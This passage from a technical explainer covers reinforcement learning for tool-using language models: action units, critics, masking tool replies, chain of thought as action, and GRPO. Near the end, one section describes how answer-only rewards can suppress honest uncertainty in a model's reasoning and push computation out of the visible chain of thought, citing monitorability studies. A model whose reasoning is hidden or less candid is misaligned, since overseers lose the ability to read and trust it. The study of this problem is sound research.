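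The choice of action unit can change the best policy. In the bug example, an immediate patch succeeds with probability 0.5 and a patch after a search with probability 0.9. With a discount of 0.99 per turn, searching delays the reward by one turn and is worth 0.891, which is still better than the 0.5 from patching immediately. With the same discount per token, a search turn of n tokens multiplies the 0.9 by 0.99ⁿ. For 200 tokens the result is 0.12, so the best policy patches immediately, at random. Searching is better only if the search turn takes 58 tokens or fewer, including reasoning.

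Token-level training therefore usually sets γ = 1, and *GEM* notes that the successful examples do so. Treating the whole interaction as one action has the same effect because there are no later steps to discount, and it removes the incentive to solve a problem quickly. *GEM*'s algorithm treats each turn as an action, partly because this allows any discount factor.

### The values a learner must estimate

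Many training methods use a critic, a second network that predicts the value of a state, to provide the baseline for the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, normally has one. At the token level, the critic predicts a value before every token, even in the middle of a sentence or tool call. At the turn level, it predicts one value per turn, just before the model starts writing. At the response level, it predicts only one value per prompt, and the average score of several responses to that prompt can serve as the baseline instead.

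Suppose in the bug example the policy searches half the time and always follows the reply. The value at the start is then 0.7. A search has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and an immediate patch has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. A turn-level method gives 0.2 to every token of the search turn. A token-level method with exact values gives 0.2 to the token that commits the model to a search and zero to tokens that just complete the command. Without discounting, the token advantages add up to the turn advantage, because each token's advantage is the change in value it causes.

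With exact values, token-level and turn-level methods produce the same expected update, and the token-level update usually has less noise. The argument for turns is that critics are not exact. Zhou and colleagues compare upper bounds on the error of the estimated advantages and find that, for turns of L tokens, the token-level bound is larger by a factor of about γ√L. Errors accumulate over L times as many steps, while dividing each turn into L training examples reduces the statistical error by a factor of only about √L. For γ = 0.95 and turns of 64 tokens, the token-level bound is 7.6 times larger. This is a worst-case result, so a token-level critic may do much better than its bound on a particular task.

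Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, give a different reason. Within a turn, each new state adds a single token to the previous one, but between turns the state also gains a block of text from the environment. They argue that this mixture of small and large changes makes a token-level critic less accurate. At the turn level, every step adds one response from the model and one reply from the environment.

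The level also affects how quickly credit fades. PPO commonly computes advantages with the recursion

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ,  Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁,

where V is the critic's prediction and λ is between 0 and 1. A λ of 1 relies on the rewards that actually followed, while lower values rely more on the critic's next predictions, which reduces noise but adds bias. Information from later steps shrinks by γλ per step. Li and colleagues found γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 to work well for turns. If the same settings applied to tokens, the result of a 40-token turn would reach its first token with about 1% of its weight. They conclude that token-level PPO has to keep both parameters at 1.

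When the discount factor and the λ of generalized advantage estimation are both 1 and the only reward comes at the end, a token's advantage is the final score minus the critic's prediction at that point. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *VETTA* that two tokens in the same turn then receive different credit only because the critic's predictions differ. These differences do not measure what would have happened if the model had written another token.

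### Comparisons on the same tasks

Zhou and colleagues' method, ArCHer, combines turn-level and token-level learning. A turn-level critic learns from stored interactions, and its advantage estimate for a complete turn is the reward for training the policy token by token. Zhou and colleagues tested ArCHer with GPT-2, a small early language model, on Twenty Questions, in which the agent must identify one of 157 words and loses a point for every question until it succeeds. Token-level PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average return just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000.

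The hundredfold gap does not isolate the effect of levels, because ArCHer also reuses data from earlier policies, whereas PPO discards its data after each round of updates. Zhou and colleagues also set both γ and λ to 0.95 for PPO, which would considerably weaken distant rewards if the software applied these values at each token.

Li and colleagues compared two versions of PPO, so both used a critic without ArCHer's store of old data. They reported the average reward on WebShop and Sokoban. Chen and colleagues later compared token-level and turn-level PPO on Sokoban and on ScienceWorld, a text environment with simple scientific tasks. Their Sokoban agent received an image of a six-by-six board with one box and had at most 15 turns. They trained each method for 150 updates, with 128 trajectories per update.

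| Study and task | Model | Measure | Token-level | Turn-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | Average reward | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Li and colleagues, WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning off | Average reward | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Li and colleagues, WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | Average reward | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Li and colleagues, Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Average reward | 1.93 | 2.29 |
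| Li and colleagues, Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Average reward | 2.90 | 3.74 |
| Chen and colleagues, Sokoban, reward for completion only | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Success rate | 35.4% | 78.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, Sokoban, rewards along the way | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Success rate | 29.2% | 78.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, ScienceWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | Success rate | 40.6% | 50.7% |

Turn-level PPO did better in every row, but on WebShop the margin was only 0.01 to 0.03. GRPO, which uses no critic, scored 0.72 and 0.78 in the first two of Li and colleagues' WebShop settings, and its training collapsed in the other three.

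The studies also differ in their WebShop results. Chen and colleagues found that token-level PPO did slightly better on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and led by more with a 7-billion-parameter one. Turn-level PPO did better on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. In both studies, the two versions of PPO differed both in their value estimates and in whether they limited changes in probability for single tokens or for whole turns.

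A further experiment by Chen and colleagues removes that difference. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on WebShop with the same token-by-token update rule throughout, and varied the advantages and the critic's training. The model succeeded on 44.8% of tasks when the critic was trained only on token-level values, and on 68.0% with turn-level values. When the critic learned both kinds of value but the policy still received only token-level advantages, success was 67.4%. The 44.8% result was therefore mostly due to poorly learned values rather than to token-level credit. These figures come from one training run per setting, and the turn-level advantages used γ and λ of 0.95, while the token-level ones used 1.

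Their own method, VETTA, subtracts the average token advantage over a turn from each token's advantage, then adds the result to the turn's advantage. The token advantages therefore only redistribute credit within the turn. In the same WebShop experiment, VETTA reached 72.8%, while adding the two advantages without the subtraction reached 55.0%. VETTA also had the highest success rates on Sokoban with completion rewards (84.9%) and ScienceWorld (52.2%). The best weight for the token advantages depended on the task. Tripling this weight raised success on WebShop from 59.7% to 73.8% but lowered it on ALFWorld from 91.9% to 79.8%.

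### Why tool replies are not actions

Tool replies are part of the history whether an action is a token, a turn or a whole response, but they are not actions themselves, because the environment produces them. Each reply contributes a factor P(o | h, a) to the probability of a trajectory. This factor does not depend on the model's weights, so it does not belong in the policy update.

Training code can easily mistake tool output for the model's own actions, because a language model assigns a probability to any text, including a web page it did not write. If the code treats the whole conversation as model output, it adds a term of the form advantage × ∇ log π(reply | history) for each tool reply. The average of ∇ log π is zero for tokens the model samples, which is why subtracting a baseline introduces no bias, but for tool text the average generally points towards predicting the tool's output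 more accurately. The model would learn to make the retrieved passages more probable after a good score and less probable after a bad one. Neither change directly improves its searches or answers, but both alter the weights that produce them.

The standard remedy is to mask the tool replies, as training code already does with the prompt. Masking removes them from the loss but keeps them in the input, so the model still conditions on them.

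Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the mask in *Search-R1*. They trained models with PPO to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia, with up to four actions per question and three passages per search. The only reward was 1 for an answer that exactly matched the reference and 0 otherwise. They trained on questions from two data sets and tested on those two and five others.

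With the mask, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly across the seven data sets. Without it, the average was 34.3%, and the model did worse on every data set. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% with the mask and 26.2% without it. Jin and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but the smaller model did slightly better without the mask on two data sets, Musique (5.3% without, 4.9% with) and Bamboogle (10.4% without, 8.8% with).

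The same rule applies to any other text that software inserts. If the model produces neither a search nor an answer, the Search-R1 software appends a note that the action was incorrect and the model should rethink. This note is in the first person, as if the model had written it, but it is still part of the environment's response.

Luo and colleagues avoid the mask by splitting each trajectory into separate model calls. Each call becomes a training example with an input, an output and a reward, and tool replies appear only in the inputs. They argue that masks tie the training code too closely to the agent's program, make debugging harder and break the continuous token positions that models rely on. The last objection does not seem to apply to Search-R1's mask, which changes the loss but leaves the input sequence intact. A stronger reason to use separate calls is that they can handle agents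 that rebuild their input at each step instead of extending it.

Luo and colleagues currently give every call in an episode the same final return. If the baseline is fixed and each call's input is the full history, the total gradient is then the same as for one long masked sequence, apart from how the code averages over tokens and calls. But the averaging can matter. Suppose one attempt at a task fails with one call and scores 0, while another succeeds with three calls and scores 1. The average score is 0.5 over attempts but 0.75 over calls. If the baseline is the average over calls rather than attempts, the advantage of each call in the successful attempt falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and that of the call in the failed attempt falls from −0.5 to −0.75.

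## Chain of thought as a kind of action

Masking separates the text that the environment produces from the text that the model writes. The model's text includes tool calls, which make something happen outside the conversation, and final answers, which go to the grader. Much of what a reasoning model writes, however, consists of thoughts, which change the history but nothing in the environment. For example, if the model writes "the search points to file A" before it patches, the files, the tests and the bug stay the same.

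In the history MDP a thought is an action like any other, because it changes the state. It affects the return only through the actions that follow it. If y is a thought and a is an environment action, the probability of a is

π(a | h) = Σ_y π(y | h) · π(a | h, y).

Training can therefore make a good action more likely in two ways. It can change how the model acts after a given thought, or it can make the thoughts that lead to the action more common.

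Thoughts also differ from searches. Like a thought, the search in the bug example leaves the program unchanged, but its reply raises the belief in one file from 0.5 to 0.9. A thought does not change the belief, because the model writes it without access to the hidden state, so it adds no new information about the world.

### The thought MDP

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, ask why training that rewards only results should produce reasoning. Their thought MDP extends an ordinary MDP with a set of thought states m, a set of thought actions c, and a rule that gives the next thought state. At each step, the policy uses the environment state s and the thought state m to choose either an environment action or a thought action.

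| | Environment action | Thought action |
|---|---|---|
| Environment state | Changes with probability p(s′ \| s, a) | Stays the same |
| Thought state | Stays the same | Changes |
| Reward | r(s, a) | 0 |
| Discount for the step | γ | γ |

Hanna and Corrado treat the question and the graded text as a language model's environment state, and all other output as its thought state. The same word can belong to either state, depending on where it occurs. For an agent with tools, the natural environment state is the history without the thoughts.

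The analysis rests on three assumptions:

- Each thought leads to one definite thought state. This holds for text that the software simply appends.
- No reward is negative. If a failed test cost one point and a pass earned nothing, an agent with a discount factor below 1 would do best to think forever and never submit a patch.
- The agent can reach a positive reward from every state. Otherwise it might not matter whether it thinks or acts.

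The environment must also stay unchanged while the agent thinks, an assumption that fits a code repository better than a busy road. Finally, Hanna and Corrado discount thoughts and environment actions equally, though they mention using a discount of γ^(1/k) per thought if each thought takes 1/k as long as an action.

### Why an optimal policy does not need to think

Under these assumptions, Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy never takes a thought action. Let V\*(s) be the best return available from s with environment actions alone. Thoughts cannot raise it, because neither the transitions nor the rewards depend on the thought state. Taking the best environment action right away achieves V\*(s), while thinking first and then acting optimally achieves only γV\*(s), which is smaller.

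The last step requires γ < 1. With γ = 1, the usual choice in token-level training, the two returns are equal, so thinking is unnecessary but harmless as long as the agent eventually acts.

The proof also compares all possible policies, including ones that no real network could carry out. An optimal policy for arithmetic writes the sum of any list of numbers immediately. A language model can do only limited computation before each token, so the best policy it can implement may well need written steps. Hanna and Corrado leave agents with limited capacity to future work.

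### Thoughts as policy improvement

An imperfect policy may still benefit from thinking. Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, a standard method that computes the value of every action under the current policy, switches each state to its best action, and repeats. Take a state in which the policy currently chooses an environment action. A thought that leads from m to m′ replaces that action only if

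γV(s, m′) > Q(s, m, a) for every environment action a,

where Q is the value of taking a once and then following the current policy. The policy's present choice is one of the actions on the right, so V(s, m′) must be greater than V(s, m). The model already acts better after the thought than before it. In this sense a thought is a step of policy improvement that the agent carries out on the spot, for the state it is in. If policy iteration selects several thoughts in a row, each must lead to a higher value than the one before. Thinking stops when the next gain would no longer make up for the discount.

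Thinking can emerge during training only if the starting policy already acts better after writing some thoughts, because a model that acts the same way whatever it has written gains nothing from writing.

Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a line of ten positions, a goal at the right end and two thought states. Under the starting policy, the agent walks away from the goal in the first thought state and towards it in the second. After one round of policy iteration with γ = 0.9, the agent switches to the second thought state and then walks to the goal. Switching is better because it corrects all the later moves, whereas a single step to the right in the first thought state would be followed by more steps to the left. By the fourth round the agent goes straight to the goal from nearby positions, and after ten rounds it no longer thinks at any position.

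### A search result that the model does not use

Suppose the model in the bug example has searched and received the reply "A", so the belief that the bug is in file A is 0.9. If it patches immediately, it always chooses the less likely file, B. If it first writes a note that the result points to file A, it always patches A. The tests pass with probability 0.1 without the note and 0.9 with it, although the note adds no information.

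If the model writes the note with probability w, its expected return after a search is 0.1 + 0.8w, which is 0.3 when w = 0.25. The note then has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and an immediate patch has an advantage of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. REINFORCE therefore makes the model write the note more often, even though the grader only runs the tests.

Training is more likely to eliminate the search than the note. The model follows the search reply only when it writes the note, so while w is below one half, training makes searches rarer, as it does for any model that usually ignores the reply. In the episodes that still contain a search, training makes notes more common. If searches disappear before w passes one half, the model learns neither to search nor to write the note.

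An exact step of policy iteration would skip the note. It would compute that patching A passes 90% of the time and switch to that action directly. Training on samples cannot do this here, because the model never patches A without the note. Hanna and Corrado give a condition for a related case, in which an agent has to discover a goal by trial and error. Thoughts reduce an upper bound on the problem's effective horizon, a measure of how difficult it is to learn, if

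p_c · p₁ > p₀,

where p_c is the least probability of the thought, and p₁ and p₀ are the least probabilities of success with and without it. In the bug example the corresponding figures are 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and 0.1.

Discounting limits how long a useful note can be. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a note of n tokens reduces the 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.99ⁿ, which stays above 0.1 for up to 218 tokens. Without discounting, a note of any length is worthwhile for this model, and dropping it later would not raise the final score.

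### Tests of the theory

Hanna and Corrado first checked whether language models meet the condition V(s, m′) > V(s, m). They gave eleven open models 1,000 addition problems, each with five four-digit numbers. One version of the prompt ended after the problem, and the other added the correct partial sums so that only the last addition remained.

Without the partial sums, no model answered more than 7.2% correctly. With them, accuracy ranged from 28.5% for Tulu-2-7b to 96.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had scored 5.1% without them. Being larger did not help Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answer directly. It scored 0.9% without the partial sums and 95.2% with them. The test shows that the right thoughts are valuable to these models. But the researchers supplied the thoughts, which included most of the arithmetic, and did not then train the models, so the test does not show how often a model would write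 such steps itself.

Hanna and Corrado's second experiment did involve training. The agent moves on a five-by-five grid and can also output the letters A, B and C, which don't affect the grid. The researchers first trained a small transformer to imitate an agent that output A before heading for the lower right corner and B before heading for the upper left. They then used REINFORCE to teach the transformer a new task, visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left, with a reward of 1 for success.

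The agent that could output letters learned much faster than an otherwise identical agent that could not. Agents that skipped the imitation stage learned nothing, whether or not they could output letters. The share of the successful agent's steps that were thoughts fell from about 30% to about 15%, or roughly two in a 14-step episode. It had learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. An optimal policy would have dropped the letters, but the trained agent kept them.

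The pretrained agent without letters also learned the task eventually, which surprised the researchers. Two or three consecutive moves down tended to trigger the rest of the walk to the lower right corner, because the transformer reads its own past moves. Environment actions can thus partly substitute for thoughts when the policy reads the whole history.

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* applies a similar idea to language models. Before each action, the model writes a short strategy, sampled with more randomness than the rest of its output. Varying the strategy is more likely to change the outcome than adding randomness to the actions, which often has little effect, as when a phone-operating agent taps a different point on the same button. On coding problems used for training, this method reached a success rate of 73%, compared with 64% for the best alternative.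 Given 2,048 attempts at each problem, the starting model had solved only 69% of them. The method also shows the model strategies from earlier attempts and error messages from failed programs, so the strategy text is not the only cause of the improvement.

### Where a search agent's gains come from

The bug example rests on the assumption that the model's weakness lay in using the search result. In *CO-GRAFT*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) measured how far this is true of real search agents, including models trained with Search-R1. They divided each agent's output into four roles: reasoning, the decision to search or answer, the search query, and the final answer. The trained agent and its untrained version then wrote each trajectory together, each handling certain roles, while the search engine responded live to their queries.

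Assigning each of the four roles to one of two models gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Chandradevan and colleagues tested all of them on 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions require several pieces of evidence. They measured each role's contribution by its Shapley value, the average gain from handing that role to the trained model, taken over all orders in which the four roles can be handed over. For Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, training raised accuracy by 29.4 points. Handing over only the reasoning raised it by 18.8 points, and the Shapley value of reasoning was 20.6 points, or 70% of the total gain.

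The table shows accuracy before and after training and the percentage of the gain credited to each role.

| Model and data set | Accuracy | Reasoning | Decision | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base, Natural Questions | 15.8 → 45.2 | 70 | 7 | 6 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B base, HotpotQA | 9.2 → 38.9 | 81 | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, Natural Questions | 25.5 → 48.2 | 40 | 9 | 13 | 38 |
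| Qwen2.5-7B base, HotpotQA | 18.3 → 44.1 | 45 | 18 | 5 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B base, Natural Questions | 12.6 → 44.2 | 33 | 18 | 15 | 34 |
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct, Natural Questions | 12.7 → 28.8 | −23 | 41 | 16 | 66 |

Better queries contributed little. Chandradevan and colleagues put the queries' share at no more than 15%, although their results include a few values of 16%. In a further test on two Qwen models, giving the untrained model the passages that the trained agent had retrieved added at most 3 points. Having the trained agent do the reasoning added 11 to 22 points, even when the passages stayed the same. As in the bug example, the untrained model often had the evidence but failed to use it.

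Some gains appeared only when trained roles were combined. For Llama-3.2-3B on Natural Questions, the trained reasoning alone raised the score by 0.1 points and the trained decisions alone lowered it by 2.5, but the two together raised it by 6.4. The agents also may not have learned to judge when they had enough evidence. In the same two Qwen models, using a fixed number of searches per question scored within one point of the trained decisions, although the researchers chose that number using the test questions.

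The reasoning share probably overstates how much the models' thinking improved. Chandradevan and colleagues count planning, interpreting passages and some formatting as reasoning, and Qwen2.5-3B gave a properly formatted answer to only 53% of Natural Questions before training, against 98% afterwards. Formatting also explains much of the answer share, which fell from 38% to −5% for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions when the scoring was more lenient. In the mixed trajectories, each model also has to continue text that it might never have written itself.

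### Rewards for the answer also change the thoughts

A grader that reads only the final output still affects the thoughts before it, partly because the thoughts and the output belong to the same trajectory. The update applies the trajectory's advantage to every token the model wrote, so thoughts that tend to precede high scores become more frequent.

Reinforcing notes in the chain of thought according to the rewards that follow them teaches the model to write useful notes, but it can also remove honest ones. Suppose the grader deducts 0.2 points whenever the final message to the user expresses doubt. If such a message follows 60% of notes that mention uncertainty and 10% of notes that do not, the deduction averages 0.12 points for the first group and 0.02 for the second. Training will then make notes that mention uncertainty rarer, even though the grader's input never includes them.

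The second way is through shared weights, because the same network writes the thoughts and the answers. Even an update computed only on answer tokens can therefore change how the model thinks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns of this effect when developers train final outputs to score well under a model of human preferences. Masking the thoughts in the update would block the first route but not the second, and it would also remove direct credit for useful thoughts.

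Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, examined how strongly training on answers can draw on thinking behaviour stored in the same weights. Their Qwen3 models write a long reasoning block before the response in thinking mode, while in non-thinking mode the chat template inserts an empty block. Zhu and colleagues trained the models on mathematics only in non-thinking mode, rewarding correct final answers. The working in these responses still counts as thought in Hanna and Corrado's sense, because the grader ignores it.

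On 90 competition problems, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 17% to 43%. Its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and the frequency of words and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13.0 per response. The original model's accuracy in thinking mode was still much higher, at 74%.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the gain came from the existing thinking mode. They identified eight directions in the network's activations that distinguish the two modes. While the trained model wrote its responses, they reset its components along these directions to the values the original model would have had for the same text. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%. The original model scored 18.9%, so the reset removed 75% of the gain. Resetting eight directions chosen for their large variance removed 22%, and resetting random directions had almost no effect.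 Giving the trained model's components to the original model produced half of the gain.

Zhu and colleagues also traced the shift to the training signal. Among responses to the same question, the correct ones resembled the thinking mode slightly more than the wrong ones. A single update based on the responses' advantages moved the model's activations towards that mode, but an update with the advantages shuffled among responses to the same question did not. This fits Hanna and Corrado's theory, in which training selects useful behaviour that the network already contains. The experiment does not separate the two routes, because each response contained both working and an answer, and it does not measure how rewards for answers change the text inside a reasoning block.

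### Reasoning that the model never writes

A network also computes internal activations before it samples each token, but the history records only the token. This does not affect the Markov property. The activations depend only on the history and the weights, so they belong to the policy, and adding them to the state would not improve predictions of the next tool reply.

The omission matters to anyone who reads the history to find out why the model acted. If the model in the bug example learned to patch file A directly, it would still have to connect the search reply with the right file, but the conversation would not show that step. When thoughts carry a discount, the theory's optimal policy acts without them.

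Hanna and Corrado's sums without partial results are a simple test of such unwritten computation, and all eleven models did poorly. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), found that models reason better without a written chain of thought when their base model predicts text more accurately, and that some architectural changes also improve this reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiles further evidence that prediction accuracy is linked to reasoning without a written chain of thought, and argues that developers should publish how the two are related in their own models.

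## Treating the policy as one distribution over whole trajectories

The model's thoughts, tool calls and answers all enter a trajectory's probability as factors that depend on the model's weights. If each trajectory receives a single score, we can ignore the individual steps and treat the policy as one probability distribution over complete trajectories. This view makes the training update easy to derive, but it describes the best policy less reliably because some of the factors come from the environment and training cannot change them.

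### The policy gradient

In product notation, the probability of a trajectory τ in the history MDP is

P(τ) = ρ(h₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · ∏ₜ P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ).

Let R(τ) be the trajectory's score. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected score, J = Σ_τ P(τ) · R(τ). The gradient follows in four steps.

1. The score of a finished trajectory does not depend on the weights, so ∇J = Σ_τ ∇P(τ) · R(τ).
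2. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇P(τ) = P(τ) · ∇ log P(τ). The sum therefore becomes an average over sampled trajectories, ∇J = E[R(τ) · ∇ log P(τ)].
3. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, log P(τ) = log ρ(h₀) + Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ) + Σₜ log P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ).
4. The prompt and reply terms do not contain the weights, so their gradients are zero.

What remains is

∇J = E[R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)].

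At the token level, the sum runs over every token the model wrote. Tool replies drop out, which is the formal reason for masking them.

The environment still affects the result, because it determines which trajectories occur and how they score. Suppose the model in the bug example searches with probability q and always follows the reply. The derivative of log q is 1/q, and that of log(1 − q) is −1/(1 − q), so the formula gives

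q · (1/q) · 0.9 − (1 − q) · 1/(1 − q) · 0.5 = 0.4.

This matches 0.4, the slope of the expected return 0.5 + 0.4q. A trainer can estimate the slope by counting passed tests, without knowing that the search tool is right 90% of the time.

### When one score is enough

An action can affect only the rewards that come after it. The usual policy gradient therefore multiplies each term ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) by the return that follows step t. If the only reward comes at the end and is not discounted, this return is the same at every step, so one score per trajectory is enough.

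Suppose instead that each search incurs an immediate penalty of 0.05. A search followed by a successful patch then has a total return of 0.95, but the return from the patch onward is 1. Using 0.95 for both actions still gives the right update on average, but it adds noise because the patch could not have affected the earlier search penalty. With a discount of 0.99 per turn and no search penalty, the returns would be 0.99 for the search and 1 for the patch.

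A terminal reward may have several components. Frans and colleagues reward their coding agent at the end of the rollout with a weighted sum of scores for completing the task and for properties such as style. InstructGPT applies its penalty at every token, so that penalty is not a terminal reward.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) applies the one-score form to several attempts at the same question. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model trained by DeepSeek. The algorithm samples G outputs y₁, …, y_G from the current model, obtains their scores r₁, …, r_G, and gives every token of output i the advantage

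Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores).

It then adjusts the weights to increase

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ { min[wᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ] − β Dᵢₜ },

where |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output. The other parts are as follows.

- The ratio wᵢₜ is the probability of token t under the weights being trained, divided by its probability under the weights that produced the sample. It equals 1 until the first update.
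- The clip function limits the ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Together with the minimum, it removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once the ratio has left this range in the direction that the advantage favours.
- The penalty Dᵢₜ equals x − log x − 1, where x is the token's probability under a fixed reference model divided by its probability under the model in training. It estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets its weight.

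For an agent with tools, the sums and |yᵢ| cover only the tokens the model wrote. Dividing by |yᵢ| gives each token in a longer output less weight.

DeepSeek sampled 64 outputs per question, set β to 0.04 and made only one update per batch of samples. All the ratios are then 1, so clipping has no effect. Differentiating the expression gives each token the update

[Aᵢ + β(x − 1)] · ∇ log π(token | preceding text),

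apart from the averaging factors. This is REINFORCE with a standardised score, plus a correction that raises the probability of tokens the model has made rarer than in the reference model. Because the penalty is part of the loss rather than the reward, the reward remains terminal and the advantages stay simple.

GRPO also needs no critic. Lambert notes that this saves the memory for one set of model weights, but that it usually requires many more samples per prompt because the advantage depends entirely on comparisons within the group.

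Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a program, and two pass the tests. The calculation is

- mean: 2/8 = 0.25;
- standard deviation: √[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8] = √0.1875 = 0.433;
- advantage of a pass: 0.75/0.433 = +1.73;
- advantage of a failure: −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

Every token the model wrote in the two successful attempts gets an advantage of +1.73, whether or not it helped, and every token in the other six gets −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

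The size of the advantages depends on how rare success was.

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight attempts pass or all fail, the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a small constant in the denominator to prevent this. The advantages are then all zero, and the group contributes only the penalty.

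Subtracting the group mean hardly changes the gradient. Each attempt's own score is part of the mean, which shrinks its expected update by a factor of 7/8 in a group of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. If a question has pass probability p and the group is large, the expected update is

∇p / √(p(1 − p)),

leaving aside the averaging over tokens. This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, which rises whenever p rises. For a single question, the update therefore still points towards a higher pass rate. Across questions, however, it gives more weight to very hard and very easy ones. A gain of one percentage point counts about five times as much at a pass rate of 1% as at 50%, so GRPO does not exactly maximise the average pass rate.

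Versions of the algorithm differ in other details. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which studies mathematical reasoning with tools, omits the KL penalty. Frans and colleagues used 32 rollouts per group.

### A policy chooses a plan

The policy gradient derivation is exact whether or not the tools are predictable, but this is not true of every argument that treats the policy as a distribution over trajectories.

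If the model answers without tools, its policy can realise any distribution over responses. Given a target distribution D, it only has to choose each token with probability

D(text so far plus the token) / D(text so far).

A real network may be unable to compute these probabilities, but nothing in the environment rules them out.

Random tool replies do rule out some distributions. In the bug example with at most one search, there are six possible conversations before the final test. Two are an immediate patch to file A or file B. The other four are a search that returns "A" or "B", followed by a patch to either file. An arbitrary distribution over six outcomes has five free numbers, but a policy sets only four: two for the first action and one for the patch after each reply. The fifth is the chance that the search returns "A", which is one half whatever the model does. So no policy can produce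 the conversation "search, reply A, patch A" every time.

The model can choose a plan, which is a rule for what to do after each possible reply. The plan "search, then patch the file named in the reply" can lead to either of two conversations, depending on which reply the environment returns.

### Kuhn's theorem

An agent can draw a whole plan at random at the start and then follow it without further randomness, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. A language model instead samples each action as it goes, which is a behavioural strategy. Kuhn's theorem of 1953 gives a condition under which the two are equivalent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) restates the theorem in reinforcement learning terms.

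The condition is perfect recall, which means that at every decision, the agent's information determines which actions it has already taken and what it knew when it took them. With perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that gives the same probabilities to all outcomes, and vice versa.

To build the behavioural strategy, find the plans that would have produced the model's own actions in history h, given the replies in h. Then

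π(a | h) = (weight of those plans that choose a next) / (weight of all those plans).

Suppose the agent in the bug example has two equally likely plans, both of which begin with a search. One then patches the file named in the reply, and the other always patches file A. The policy equivalent to this mixture of plans always searches, patches A after the reply "A", and patches A or B with equal probability after the reply "B". The mixture succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The policy succeeds with probability 0.9 after "A" and 0.5 after "B", which also averages to 0.7.

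The construction needs perfect recall because later actions may have to match an earlier random choice. Suppose an agent must rename a function in two files and can use either of two new names, as long as both files use the same one. If it picks a name at random at the start and uses it in both files, the names always match. But if the first edit is no longer in the model's input when it makes the second, a policy that picks each name with probability one half for each edit will match in only half of the episodes. The policy could still get the best score by always using the same name, but it can no longer vary the name across episodes and always match.

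Randomness can also help an agent with limited memory. In Garrido-Merchán's example, an agent moves along a corridor of four cells and can't tell the two middle cells apart. If it always moves left or always moves right in those cells, it can get trapped. The theorem's statement about imperfect recall excludes this case because the agent can meet the same observation twice in one episode.

Garrido-Merchán points out that perfect recall depends on the architecture rather than the task. A transformer has it if its context window covers the entire episode, but not if the context is truncated. If a language model uses its thoughts to settle on a plan, the record of the episode must include those thoughts.

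With perfect recall, a policy is equivalent to a distribution over plans. Its expected return is the average of the plans' returns, so the best single plan does at least as well as the policy.

### Penalised training as Bayesian inference

For training with a KL penalty, the whole-trajectory view provides a formula for the best policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, consider a model that writes a text x and receives a reward r(x). Training maximises

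E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the model before training and KL(π, π₀) is the average of log[π(x)/π₀(x)] over texts that π writes. The best policy is

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this expression into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β · KL(π, π\*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π = π\*.

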